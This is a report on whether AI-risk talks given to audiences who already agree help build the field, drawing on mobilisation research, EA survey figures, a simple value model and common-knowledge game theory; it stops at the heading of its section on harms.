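# Preaching to the choir: do AI risk talks to people who already agree help build the field?

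## What the dispute is about and who AI risk talks reach

People who work on the dangers of advanced AI disagree about whether a speaker with one free evening does more good by talking to people who already share the worry or to people who don't. Critics of the first choice call it "preaching to the choir", which Phrase Finder's *Preaching to the choir* explains as pointlessly trying to convince people of an opinion they already hold. Because pointlessness is part of the meaning, anyone who applies the phrase to a talk already partly assumes that the talk does little good.

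In this report, AI risk means the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. This wording is close to a question that AI researchers answered in a 2023 survey and that Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience of a book talk at Harvard. This narrow definition excludes job losses, deepfakes and mass surveillance, though many people dislike AI for those reasons, and a campaigner against a local data centre may never have thought about extinction.

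In a persuaded audience, most people accept that AI risk is serious before the speaker begins. Outsiders are people who have not accepted this, whether they oppose the idea, are undecided or have never heard of it. Members of a persuaded audience need not agree on a remedy. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide, and a listener can believe the danger is real but think that proposal is hopeless.

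Field-building is work meant to increase the number, skill and coordination of the people working on a problem. In a 2024 account of its history, MIRI says it did roughly this from about 2006 to 2012, when it was trying to establish communities and fields of inquiry around existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and around better reasoning in general. A talk can be good publicity without building the field. An hour of television that leaves a million viewers slightly more worried may add nobody to the field, while a seminar for twenty people who were already worried may lead two of them to change jobs and join it.

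### Agreeing, knowing the arguments, and acting on them

A singer in a choir believes the doctrine, knows the sermon and turns up on Sundays. Listeners at AI risk talks are less tidy.

Agreement means accepting that AI risk is serious, and familiarity means how much of the argument a person has already heard. Either can occur without the other. A machine-learning researcher may know every step of the case and reject it, while someone who picked up the worry from a headline may be unable to give a single reason for it. At the Harvard talk, where 93% of respondents already agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, Kestin and Soares found no significant link between how much people had heard of the arguments and how high they rated the risk beforehand. An audience that already agrees may therefore still have a lot to learn about the arguments.

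Acting is a further step, and it takes many forms. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI asked readers who already shared its concern to talk to friends and family about it, pass on introductory material, vote with the subject in mind and, if they were good communicators, apply for a job. People also act when they give money, phone a legislator, protest outside a company's offices or leave a career for safety research. Most people who agree with a doctrine do not go on to spread it. John Stuart Mill made a similar distinction in 1867, when he remarked that a critic was preaching to someone who was not only converted but "an actual missionary of the same doctrine" (Oxford English Dictionary, quoted in Wilton (2005), *"Preaching to the choir" (1970)*).

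In 1984, Bert Klandermans, who studies protest at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, gave separate names to the two jobs of a movement's organisers. The textbook chapter *Micromobilization* defines the first, consensus mobilisation, as convincing people to support a movement's ends and means. The second, action mobilisation, is getting people to take part. In the rest of this report, "persuasion" means changing what people believe or support, and "mobilisation" means getting people who already agree to act.

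Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2023), in *Dynamics of Mobilization*, write that persuasion first enlarges the pool of sympathisers a movement can draw from, and mobilisation then turns sympathisers into participants. Klandermans (2022), in *Consensus and Action Mobilization*, writes that without mobilisation there will be no action, even where demand for it is high. *Micromobilization* describes a Dutch sample in which 74% of people opposed new cruise missiles, while 4% joined a mass demonstration against them.

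Persuasion and mobilisation overlap somewhat. In his 1984 paper *Mobilization and participation*, Klandermans argued that a person's willingness to take part depends on the costs and benefits they expect and on what they think other people will do, which are also beliefs that a speaker can change. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, described the task this way in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. He said it is "about persuading people that they can make a difference", not that superintelligence is bad. This report classes that as mobilisation, although Sherman calls it persuading. Michaël Trazzi, who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025, said something similar in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* He said that the public already favours regulation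 and that people need to hear they have a voice with their representatives.

Two people can disagree about whether an AI risk talk was worth giving because one counts the minds it changed and the other counts the people who acted on it the next week.

### Where the talks have taken place

The Singularity Summit was an early venue for talks on AI risk. MIRI (then the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence), the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the conference at Stanford University in 2006, and it ran every year until 2012. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, it regularly drew more than 800 people, with about 25 speakers over two days. AI risk was one of many subjects. At the first summit, the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risks, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, spoke on the intelligence explosion, the idea that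 an AI able to improve itself could quickly surpass human abilities. Later programmes also covered personal genomics, regenerative medicine and a Russian project to achieve immortality by 2045.

The organisers' announcement for the third year, *Singularity Summit 2008*, gave the purpose as building a community "to further dialogue and action" on long-term issues, which is close to field-building. A correspondent for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal of technology and society, found the next year's talks dry and too detailed to absorb, and wondered whether the speakers thought they were "preaching to an audience already well acquainted with the basics". The audience may have known the basics, but it is much less clear whether they thought AI was dangerous, since the programme probably drew many people interested in the technology's promise.

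Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, supplied another audience, though not always a persuaded one. In the summer of 2015 its main conference, Effective Altruism Global, met at Google's offices in Mountain View, California, with Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the speakers. The journalist Dylan Matthews's Vox article about it, which NextBillion reposted as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), opens with an organiser telling attendees that every person in the room was trying to figure out how to save the world, but they disagreed about what to save it from. Matthews complained that a movement once mostly about global poverty was turning to research against an AI apocalypse. *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a reply from within the movement, acknowledged that the event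 had worried some participants. By 2026, Transformer could report that many of the biggest names in AI safety speak at effective altruism conferences.

Other gatherings took place behind closed doors. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet experts in economics, law and ethics. The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could share what a speaker had said without that speaker's permission, according to the institute's *AI conference* (2015) page. They did not make the conference public until it was over, according to *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people concerned about AI risk have long gathered. The post names Musk and all three founders of DeepMind among the attendees. It is not obvious that the people in the room already agreed about AI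 risk. The organisers wanted to identify research that would bring out the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls, and they needed some of the people building AI to take part.

In 2025 and 2026 the talks extended to a book tour and a street protest. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, and Soares went on tour with it. Mission Local's *Nate Soares* (2025) lists an October evening at Manny's, a venue in San Francisco. The Harvard talk followed in March 2026, with about 180 people in the room. That same month Soares spoke at Stop the AI Race, a protest in San Francisco that began outside the offices of the AI company Anthropic. Transformer estimated that it drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

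Anyone could attend these events, but audiences are self-selected. People choose which talks to attend, so an audience differs from the public before anyone speaks. When Soares spoke at a Washington bookshop, a LessWrong reader copied the announcement to the forum as *Nate Soares — If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where many of those likely to see it already knew the arguments. Harvard publicised its evening mainly to its Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to a bookshop's mailing list. The listing, Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026), carried the book's subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, and people who find that claim absurd are unlikely to come to hear it at six o'clock on a Wednesday. Speakers can choose a venue, but they have only some control over who comes.

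### From private channels to public ones

For most of its history, the field did not seek a large public audience. The work of AI safety "excluded the public by design", Transformer wrote in 2026, and took place among researchers, company executives and the policymakers they could reach directly. One reason was that people in the field feared publicity would start a race to build the systems they were worried about. They had some grounds for the fear, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the danger, also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

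Transformer credits the insider approach of working in private with part of the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration later rescinded, with the testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act and with Britain's AI Security Institute. Yet in an article arguing for a broader movement, Transformer describes the field as "mostly talking to itself". That description fits some private work poorly. An official who first hears the case in a closed meeting is an outsider, so briefing that official is persuasion. The description fits better when researchers address other researchers who already agree with them.

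MIRI is the clearest case of an organisation that changed course. For its first two decades it mainly did technical research, and its outreach mostly addressed people who might do such research themselves. In 2023 it put policy and communications first. MIRI gives several reasons: its staff had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, the newest language models were more capable than some of them had expected, and the public and politicians were more receptive to the warning than they had foreseen. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME* magazine's site for a week, and Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their probability of doom. In the document that gives these reasons, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater strength and that the debate lacked technical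 arguments aimed at government advisers and company decision-makers.

In the communications strategy that followed, MIRI named policymakers and their staff as its main audience, then their advisers, then the general public. It still included technical listeners, whom it called its biggest advocates and the only people able to hold it to a high standard. It also complained that many people who had long known about AI risk had kept silent or "only talked to other insiders". By the end of 2025 the book had been a *New York Times* bestseller, and MIRI (2025) put the audience for its authors' interviews and appearances in the millions. For 2026 MIRI planned to produce less new material and do more to help people who were raising the alarm with their own audiences. More recently it has offered 1,000 free electronic copies of the book for readers to keep or send to a relative or friend. Both plans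 rely on people who already agree to reach people who don't, so it is hard to treat speaking to the two groups as wholly separate choices.

People disagree about whether it is worth giving AI risk talks to audiences who already agree. Some think such talks add almost nothing and that speakers should seek out outsiders instead. Others think they keep the field together and get people who agree to work on the problem. A third group thinks they do harm, because people who mostly hear their own views repeated come to think more narrowly.

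## The case that talks to people who already agree add little

People who think these talks add almost nothing argue that a speaker can't persuade listeners of something they already believe. If nine in ten listeners already accept that AI risk is serious, even a very good talk can persuade only the remaining one in ten.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes on LessWrong, took this further in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025). Ruthenis wrote that advocates had mostly addressed machine-learning researchers, American policymakers, and people on the internet with an interest in the subject. Ruthenis argued that this had once worked, but that nearly everyone in those groups who was going to be persuaded already had been, and that trying to persuade the rest would have "~no value". Those people had settled on other views, and another alarming paper would not change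 their minds. If that is right, more talks can win over few people even in an audience where half disagree.

Ruthenis drew on public opinion research that distinguishes persuasion from framing. Framing changes how much weight people give to beliefs they already hold. Persuasion works poorly on people who know a subject well, and it works best the first time, because a failed attempt leaves the listener better informed and harder to persuade. Framing works better on the well informed, so speakers can still try it with experts, but Ruthenis expected most such attempts to go badly.

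Ruthenis surveyed none of these groups, and part of the claim now looks wrong. One commenter replied that machine-learning researchers revise their views all the time because the systems and experiments keep changing. Ruthenis also dismissed American policymakers. But in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), the head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, reports that 40 sitting members of Congress have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas), up from a handful in early 2023. Advocates may not have caused that rise, but policymakers were clearly willing to discuss the subject.

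CeSIA's head also doubts that minds change all at once. The post sorts policymakers into levels: some know that serious people see a problem, some are convinced, some push for safety, and a few push for it even when it hurts their own interests. One conversation rarely moves anybody up a level, and most people need to hear the same thing several times from independent sources. So a fifth talk may be the one that persuades an undecided listener. But a listener who is already convinced can only move up to the levels that involve acting, and the point about how beliefs change doesn't apply to those.

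### Who turns up

Because people choose which talks to attend, a talk on AI risk may draw too few doubters to be worthwhile. The Harvard book talk had this self-selection problem, with 93% of respondents already in agreement.

Effective altruism conferences probably draw a similar crowd. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss analysed about 1,850 responses from people in the movement, who rated how much of its resources each cause should get. About 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, including 35% who gave them the highest rating. Highly engaged respondents rated AI risks higher than less engaged respondents did, and they are presumably more likely to attend conferences.

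The 70% figure may understate how many members accept the danger, because a person can think AI risk is serious and still put malaria first. About as many respondents gave global health a top or near-top rating. The figure could also be too high, because members who dislike the movement's turn towards AI may skip its survey. The figures suggest that well under a third of a typical conference audience is unpersuaded, but they don't show whether the share is closer to 5% or 25%.

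### What else the speaker could do

Even a talk that does some good may be a poor use of the evening. The marginal value of a talk is how much good one more does, compared with not giving it or giving a different one. Critics of talks to people who already agree say that speakers forget to compare them with a different talk.

*The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), by Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, describes one alternative, which is to brief lawmakers. ControlAI campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI. In little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them backed its campaign on extinction risk and superintelligence, although experts had warned that politicians would not be receptive to these topics. Backing a campaign takes less than changing one's mind, and the lawmakers who agreed to a meeting may already have been sympathetic, but a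 talk at a safety workshop could not have won their backing.

A speaker could also make videos. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) estimated how many minutes of viewing various channels produced per dollar. It counted the creators' time as a cost even when it was unpaid, because they could have spent it on something else. Each minute was weighted by how influential the viewers are, how well the video conveys its message, and how much one wants that message to spread. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar.

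An hour's talk to 200 people gets 12,000 minutes of attention. If every minute counts equally, a good video channel would get the same amount for $40 to $80. If the talk costs $1,000 in travel, preparation and the speaker's time, each person in the hall has to count for roughly 12 to 25 average viewers for the talk to be as cost-effective as the videos.

Abramovitch and Chen gave a weight of 12 to the audience of Robert Miles, an early maker of AI safety videos, partly because three people told Abramovitch that they work in the field because of Miles. A conference audience might deserve a similar weight, since some of its members could also change careers. The estimates are rough, and one creator on the list recalculated a score of 18 as 389. The figures are also averages, so they don't show what one more video would achieve. A viewer's hundredth minute on AI risk is probably worth less than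 the first, and most people at a safety workshop have long since spent more than a hundred minutes on the subject.

The alternatives are not open to everyone. A researcher who is invited to a conference may be unable to get a meeting with a minister and may not be good on television. If the researcher is attending the conference anyway, the only extra work is preparing the talk.

### Which audiences the field neglects

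Effective altruists often choose between causes by asking how much is at stake (importance), how much progress extra effort would bring (tractability) and how little others are already doing (neglectedness). Some people use the same questions to choose audiences.

Members of the movement who have heard about AI risk and remain unconvinced do badly by this standard. They are few compared with the general population, and most are in no position to change what AI companies or governments do. In their favour, many are well educated and could move into AI work faster than a stranger could. Some joined to fight poverty or factory farming and may never have heard the case made carefully. Because they are unconvinced, talking to them is not "preaching to the choir". They are outsiders who already know the subject well, the group Ruthenis expects persuasion to fail on.

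The general public does much better on importance and neglectedness, but it influences AI mostly through politicians, and nobody knows how reliably a shift in opinion becomes law. Policymakers are few and can act directly, but speakers need access to them, which industry lobbyists usually already have. A few hundred staff at the leading AI companies make enormously important decisions, but they have heard the arguments for years. If they don't act, competition and money are the likelier reasons, so explaining the danger again would probably achieve little.

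In a post, the head of CeSIA tries to measure how neglected policymakers are, and warns readers to discount the results because they come from someone who does this work for a living. By the post's estimate, most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. In 2023, senior European Commission figures held 97 meetings on AI, 84 of them with industry and 12 with civil society. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance, 518 contained the word "cyber" and 15 contained "superintelligence". Colleagues often told CeSIA's head that someone was already covering an institution, but sometimes this meant only that one person had given one talk there in 2023.

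Much of this is one person's estimate. The post's best-known figure, about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, compares advocacy with research, not one audience with another. Even so, the average minister has probably heard the case less often than the average effective altruist.

Transformer complained that the field was mostly talking to itself while industry lobbyists and populist politicians filled the silence. It reported that one network of pro-AI political funds had raised more than $75 million. Anton Leicht, a commentator quoted in the same article, opposes building a popular movement because he fears it would drop extinction risk in favour of more popular causes and damage the credibility of the field's experts. His concern is a reason to choose outside audiences carefully, but it doesn't justify giving talks to people who already agree.

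### A simple model

A short formula helps to show what the argument depends on:

Value = N × [u × d × b + (1 − u) × c × a]

N is the number of people in the audience, and u is the share who are unpersuaded. The talk has a chance d of changing an unpersuaded listener's mind, and a changed mind is worth b. For a listener who already agrees, the talk raises the chance of taking up serious work on AI risk by c, and taking up that work is worth a. The term containing u × d × b is the value of persuasion, and the rest of the formula is the value of mobilisation.

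Nobody has measured these quantities for an AI risk talk, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 200 people come, and the talk changes one unpersuaded mind in five (d = 0.2) and leads one believer in fifty to take up the work (c = 0.02). Count a changed mind as one unit of value (b = 1) and a recruit as a units. If 90% of the audience are unpersuaded, the talk changes 36 minds and gains 0.4 recruits on average, so it is worth 36 + 0.4a. If only 10% are unpersuaded, it changes 4 minds and gains 3.6 recruits, so it is worth 4 + 3.6a. The talk to the mostly believing audience is worth more only if a is above 10, meaning that one recruit is worth more than ten changed minds.

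| Assumption | Mostly outsiders | Mostly believers | Tie when one recruit is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.2, c = 0.02 | 36 + 0.4a | 4 + 3.6a | 10 changed minds |
| Halve c to 0.01 | 36 + 0.2a | 4 + 1.8a | 20 changed minds |
| Halve d to 0.1 | 18 + 0.4a | 2 + 3.6a | 5 changed minds |
| Halve both | 18 + 0.2a | 2 + 1.8a | 10 changed minds |

Replacing one believer in the hall with one outsider gains the speaker d × b, the expected value of changing the outsider's mind, and loses c × a, the expected value of recruiting the believer. The two audiences tie when a equals d × b ÷ c. If the gain is larger than the loss, an audience of only outsiders is best. The unpersuaded share, u, doesn't affect this comparison, so a speaker can tell which kind of audience is better without knowing whether a conference hall is 5% or 25% unpersuaded. The share only affects how much value the speaker loses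 by choosing the wrong audience.

This holds only if the two audiences are the same size, and often they aren't. Someone well known in the field may fill a hall with 200 believers but attract only 50 people to a public library. With the original values of d and c, the library talk is worth 9 + 0.1a, and the talk to believers is worth more once a recruit is worth about one and a half changed minds. A television appearance seen by a million people would be worth more than the talk to believers, unless such a brief appearance changed almost nobody's mind.

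The model also ignores that some newly persuaded people will later take up the work. If one in twenty does, the two talks tie when a recruit is worth 20 changed minds instead of 10. If one in ten does, the talk to outsiders is better however valuable a recruit is, because it produces at least as many recruits as the talk to believers and changes more minds. One in ten is probably too high. In the Dutch sample from the 1980s, about one in eighteen opponents of cruise missiles joined a single march, and marching is a far smaller commitment than changing careers.

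### What the argument needs

This is a sound argument about belief. If listeners who already agreed never did anything differently after a talk, the evening with believers in the example would be worth 4 and the evening with outsiders 36. But talks to believers add little only if either c or a is small, and we can't infer the size of either from the fact that a person can't be persuaded twice.

The best reason to expect a small c is that believers have already had many prompts to act. Someone at their third effective altruism conference has walked past the recruiters' tables, received the newsletters and met people who left good jobs for safety research. If none of that persuaded them to change jobs, another talk probably won't. Some of those who do change jobs after a talk would have done so anyway, and c excludes them. If c is one in five hundred, a hall with 180 believers yields about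 one recruit for every three talks, and the speaker should prefer that hall only if a recruit is worth at least a hundred changed minds. A recruit may also add little if the field has more good applicants than jobs and each new one takes a place that somebody else would have filled.

This version is much harder to answer than the point about belief, but it depends on the assumption that a prompt that failed once will keep failing. People's circumstances change, and a student who could do nothing about AI risk at nineteen may be looking for a first job at twenty-two. And if policymakers need to hear about a danger several times before they believe in it, as CeSIA's head argues, believers may need to hear several times that they could work on it. The size of c also varies between audiences. A speaker should expect it to be close to zero at an annual retreat of safety researchers, most of whom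 already do the work, but has much less reason to expect that at a university AI safety group in the first week of term, when half the room has never been to a meeting.

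## The case that such talks hold a field together and turn agreement into work

Defenders of these talks mostly accept that a speaker can't persuade people who already agree. They expect the talks to help by affecting what those people do afterwards and whether they are still doing it a year later. Their reasons come from religion, theatre, game theory and activism, and they suggest seven ways a talk might help. Each leads to a different prediction, so a reader can accept one and doubt the rest.

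| What the talk might do | What should happen if it does |
|---|---|
| Ask listeners to act | More of them act than after the same talk without a request |
| Renew commitment | People who keep attending give up the work less often than similar people who stop |
| Teach arguments | Listeners explain the danger to others more often, and better |
| Introduce collaborators | Listeners start projects with people they first met at the event |
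| Attract undecided friends | Some of the audience are outsiders whom believers brought |
| Travel as a recording | Outsiders who would never have come watch it later |
| Show listeners that others agree | People who had kept quiet speak up, especially where several of them work together |

A questionnaire about beliefs, handed out at the door, would miss nearly all of this.

### Why believers might need to hear it again

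In "Preaching to the Choir", a 2017 essay in Harper's, Rebecca Solnit argues that people who use the phrase as a complaint misunderstand preaching. In a passage that the writer Austin Kleon quotes, she says that a sermon interprets texts the congregation already knows and treats their meaning as inexhaustible. Converting people and giving them new information are not the preacher's main aims, and she says adults, like children, love hearing the great stories more than once. She also wants people who agree with each other to ask whether they have thought critically about why they agree.

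The comparison with scripture fits AI risk awkwardly because the subject keeps changing, which arguably strengthens the case for these talks. Someone who became worried in 2023 was thinking about far weaker systems than today's, so they can learn a good deal from a talk without changing their conclusion.

In a *Journal of Politics* article also called *Preaching to the Choir?*, the political theorists Rob Goodman and Samuel Bagg explain how repetition might affect behaviour. They cite research in which the groups people identify with often predict political behaviour better than their stated opinions do. They argue that preaching shapes identity. It happens on a regular schedule, often asks for nothing specific, and has slow effects that are hard to measure. On this account, a student who thinks AI risk is serious might, after a year of talks, start to feel like someone who works on it. Goodman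 and Bagg say they are not recommending political preaching. They rely mainly on what American Protestant scholars think sermons should do, and the article includes no measurements of how sermons affected congregations.

The activist and novelist Rivera Sun gives a more practical version in Waging Nonviolence's *6 reasons why movements sing to the choir* (2023). Sun agrees that reaching past the choir is usually an organiser's hardest task, but thinks many movements are now too tired and despairing to attempt it. In Sun's account, some supporters burn out and others are distracted by their phones. Some go quiet because they assume someone else is speaking up, or because one person has dominated for so long that they didn't notice their turn had come. Sometimes supporters are loud but discordant, and outsiders who dislike the noise decide they dislike the cause.

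Sun draws on experience as an organiser and offers no data. The advice also supports lectures less than the title suggests, since much of it is to sing *with* the choir. For distracted supporters, Sun recommends uplifting songs over ones on the theme of "we're doomed unless we do something", a theme many AI risk talks share.

If talks do stop people giving up, the simple model of persuasion and recruitment leaves out part of their value. Suppose ten of the 100 safety researchers at an annual retreat would normally leave the field in the following year, and a good talk reduces that to nine. The speaker can expect to recruit almost nobody there, but the talk has kept one trained researcher, who is probably worth more to the field than one beginner. These numbers are invented, and the organisers of one retreat couldn't detect a drop as small as ten to nine.

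Tim Miller and David Román made a different defence in "Preaching to the Converted", a 1995 article in *Theatre Journal*. Critics had long used the phrase to belittle lesbian and gay theatre. According to HowlRound's *An Informal Response to "Preaching to the Converted"*, Miller and Román adopted it as a fair description of theatre made by and for a community, and likened a queer performer before a queer audience to a priest giving an Easter homily. The response takes from their account the idea that performer and audience are in conversation, so the audience is never static. Interviewed about theatre and AIDS in *Reaction readings* (Miller, 1998), Román said that communal gatherings had been, and still were, crucial in helping people make sense of the epidemic.

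People who share an identity or a worry can still be undecided about many things, including what to do next. A columnist in the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons adds that nobody accuses authors of preaching to the choir when they write for the usual mainstream reader. AI companies' developer conferences don't draw that criticism either.

But a play can be worthwhile just for what it does for its audience, while an AI risk talk is supposed to make a catastrophe less likely. Comforting the audience helps with that only if it keeps people working on the problem or gets them started.

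### Asking people to do something

Someone who already agrees may have done nothing because nobody has asked them to. Rogers, Goldstein and Fox (2018), in *Social Mobilization*, reviewed experiments on getting large numbers of people to vote, recycle or give to charity, and found that personal requests work much better than impersonal ones. A canvasser at the door raises turnout about one and a half times as much as a volunteer who phones and chats. The volunteer is about three times as effective as a paid caller with a script, who is about seven times as effective as a leaflet in the post. Together, these ratios make the canvasser about thirty times as effective as the leaflet. Bulk emails and automated calls have no effect.

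Rogers and colleagues attribute this partly to attention and partly to the awkwardness of refusing somebody face to face. A lecture also gets people's attention, but anyone in the audience can ignore the speaker's request with little awkwardness. Speakers should therefore get better results if people can respond before they leave, for instance by signing up for a meeting with an organiser standing at the back.

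The review covers small acts that matter only when many people perform them. It deliberately excludes cases in which a few people make an unusually large sacrifice, and leaving a career for safety research is such a case. The review is therefore better evidence that listeners will phone a legislator when asked than that they will quit their jobs. It also reports that people who agree to a small request become more open to a larger one of the same kind, so a speaker might first ask listeners to take a weekend course.

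One event can include both inspiration and a request. Goodman and Bagg point out that Martin Luther King's speech at the 1963 March on Washington was full of language about mountains, valleys and redemption, and that a reading of specific demands, including a higher minimum wage, followed it.

Listeners who already agree can also take the arguments to people the speaker will never meet. In *Why I preach to the choir*, the former US labour secretary Robert Reich doubts that appearing on Fox News would change many minds, because people deeply invested in one worldview rarely give it up when they hear it challenged. He thinks the people to reach are those whose minds are still open. Unlike the speaker, a listener may know which of their relatives those are.

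This works only if listeners can make the case well. In Waging Nonviolence, Sun compares supporters who are unsure of the facts to a chorister who moves her lips because she has forgotten the words. Repeating the message more forcefully won't help them, so Sun proposes role-play and media training. If Thane Ruthenis is right that a failed attempt at persuasion leaves the other person harder to persuade, 180 enthusiastic but muddled listeners without that practice could have this effect on many of the people they talk to over the holidays.

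Meeting collaborators depends even less on the speech. Rogers and colleagues cite an analysis of many cooperation experiments in which people contributed more to a common good after discussing it with one another face to face, especially in larger groups. But if an audience of 200 listens to a lecture and leaves right afterwards, hardly any of the 19,900 possible pairs will meet.

A talk for believers might also persuade outsiders, either through friends whom the believers bring or through recordings. Suppose one in ten of the 180 believers in the earlier example brings an undecided friend. That adds 18 outsiders to the 20 already there, and if the talk persuades one outsider in five, it persuades three or four more people. The friends may also listen more generously because they came with someone they trust, though sociologists who study recruitment through friends have mostly looked at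 who joins rather than who changes their mind.

A recording can soon draw more attention than the live talk. If 3,000 people each watch four minutes of it, they give the speaker as much attention as 200 people who sat through the hour. However, a talk written for people who already agree skips the steps that a newcomer needs, and the speaker could have made a better video without an audience. The recording is therefore a weak reason to accept an invitation, though it is a bonus if the speaker was going anyway.

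### Knowing that others know

Some people keep quiet about a belief because it is only safe to speak if others do too. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) describes this as a coordination problem, in which each person wants to join a group action only if others join. A protest against a government, for example, is much safer once the crowd is large enough to make arrests unlikely. Each person must receive the message "let's all go", know that the others received it, know that the others know this, and so on without end. A fact that everyone knows in this layered way is called common knowledge.

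Chwe imagines two co-workers at opposite ends of a packed bus. An acquaintance on the pavement shouts to them both to get off and have a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. Both hear the shout, but neither can tell whether the other did, so both stay on the bus.

The same thing can happen at work. Ana, Ben and Chloe are colleagues at an AI company, and each privately thinks that its next model is too dangerous to release. Each will say so at Monday's staff meeting only if the other two will. If all three speak, each gains 1. Anyone who speaks without both of the others loses 4, and silence is worth 0. If p is the chance that both the others speak, Ana gains by speaking only when

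p − 4(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 0.8.

She has to be very sure that Ben and Chloe will speak. Even if she gives each of them an 85% chance and treats the chances as independent, the chance that both will speak is only about 72%, so she should keep quiet.

At first, each of them believes that nobody else is worried, so nobody speaks. Then a manager they trust privately tells each of them that the other two are also worried and would speak on the same condition. Ana now knows that the others agree with her. But for all she knows, Ben still thinks he is alone, in which case he will say nothing and she will be exposed. Ben and Chloe reason the same way, so nobody speaks at the meeting, even though all three know that they all agree.

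The manager then tells each of them privately that the others have heard the news too. Ana now knows that Ben knows, but she doesn't know whether Ben knows that *she* knows. If he doesn't, he will expect her to stay silent, so he will stay silent too. A third round of private messages would leave the same doubt one level up.

Suppose instead that the manager calls them into one room and asks who would speak on Monday if the other two did. All three raise their hands, and each sees the others looking. Everyone now knows that all three are willing, knows that the others know it, and so on. They may still all stay silent if each suspects that the others will lose their nerve over the weekend, but they have good reason to speak.

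Hardly anyone consciously thinks through so many layers. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) accepts that ordinary coordination never reaches the ideal and that people rely on rules of thumb. In a group of three, for example, someone might settle for exchanging assurances with each of the other two. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience* (2026) proposes that people keep track of a few layers and treat any fully public event as if it supplied the rest.

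Experimental evidence also suggests that publicity matters. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, participants could work alone for a certain profit or choose to work together for a possibly larger one, which they received only if their partner made the same choice. More of them chose to work together when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs than when a messenger told both partners or each learned them separately. The participants were playing in pairs for money and did not have to worry about how an employer would react.

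People learn less about each other in a lecture hall than in the manager's office. Chwe argues that people sitting in a circle can see that everyone else is paying attention. In a lecture they mostly see the backs of heads. It becomes common knowledge that everyone heard the speaker, but not that everyone agrees, and still less who would act. Loud applause helps a little. A show of hands helps much more, but it can backfire, because if only six hands go up, the whole room learns that hardly anyone is willing to act.

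Who attends also matters. Ana gains little from learning that 200 strangers share her worry if Ben and Chloe aren't there. This argument favours a talk inside one company, university department or legislature over a conference that draws one or two people from each.

In MIRI's 2025 post *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares describes something similar among politicians. At a dinner with an elected official, Soares urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that they were much more worried that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years. Soares also reports that members of Congress had praised the forthcoming book in private, but none would endorse it publicly.

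If each of those members was waiting for the others, a public event at which several of them spoke could have freed the rest to speak. But Soares doesn't make that argument or mention common knowledge. The post's main explanation is the speaker's manner. Listeners notice embarrassment, so they take the danger more seriously when a speaker treats it as obvious and serious. This is mostly advice for addressing outsiders. Soares also mentions other people's more mundane explanation for the officials' remarks, that the officials were telling supporters what they wanted to hear. If so, there was less private agreement to reveal.

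The post is an appeal to people who already agreed, and it ends with a request to pre-order the book and help it onto the bestseller lists. The book made the lists, although nobody has shown how many of the sales came from readers of the post.

### What a lecture can do on its own

An obvious objection is that most of these benefits depend on people meeting, talking or being asked to do something, and many talks involve none of these. A speaker may talk for fifty minutes, take four questions and leave without introducing anyone or asking the audience for anything.

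Such a speaker can still teach arguments, though listeners won't get to practise them. The talk may renew some people's commitment, and someone can record it. It also makes the speaker's message common knowledge among the listeners, but doesn't show what they think of it. Making a request takes one more sentence and a show of hands takes about twenty seconds, so speakers who leave them out do so by choice. Organisers can do the rest by asking people to bring a friend and keeping the room open for an hour afterwards.

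Defenders can fairly answer that the speaker draws people who then stay to talk to each other. A group that advertises an evening of mingling may get fifteen regulars, while a well-known speaker fills the hall, so the speaker deserves some credit for the conversations that follow. But at a three-day conference with forty other sessions, the same people would have met anyway.

Several of these benefits do not require an audience that already agrees. A speaker can also ask outsiders for something, or record a talk at a public library. But a speaker needs a persuaded audience to renew commitment or to show silent believers how many of them there are. A speaker with one free evening has the best reason to spend it on such an audience when its members are close to giving up, or when they work together and each thinks nobody else is worried.

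## The case that such talks do harm

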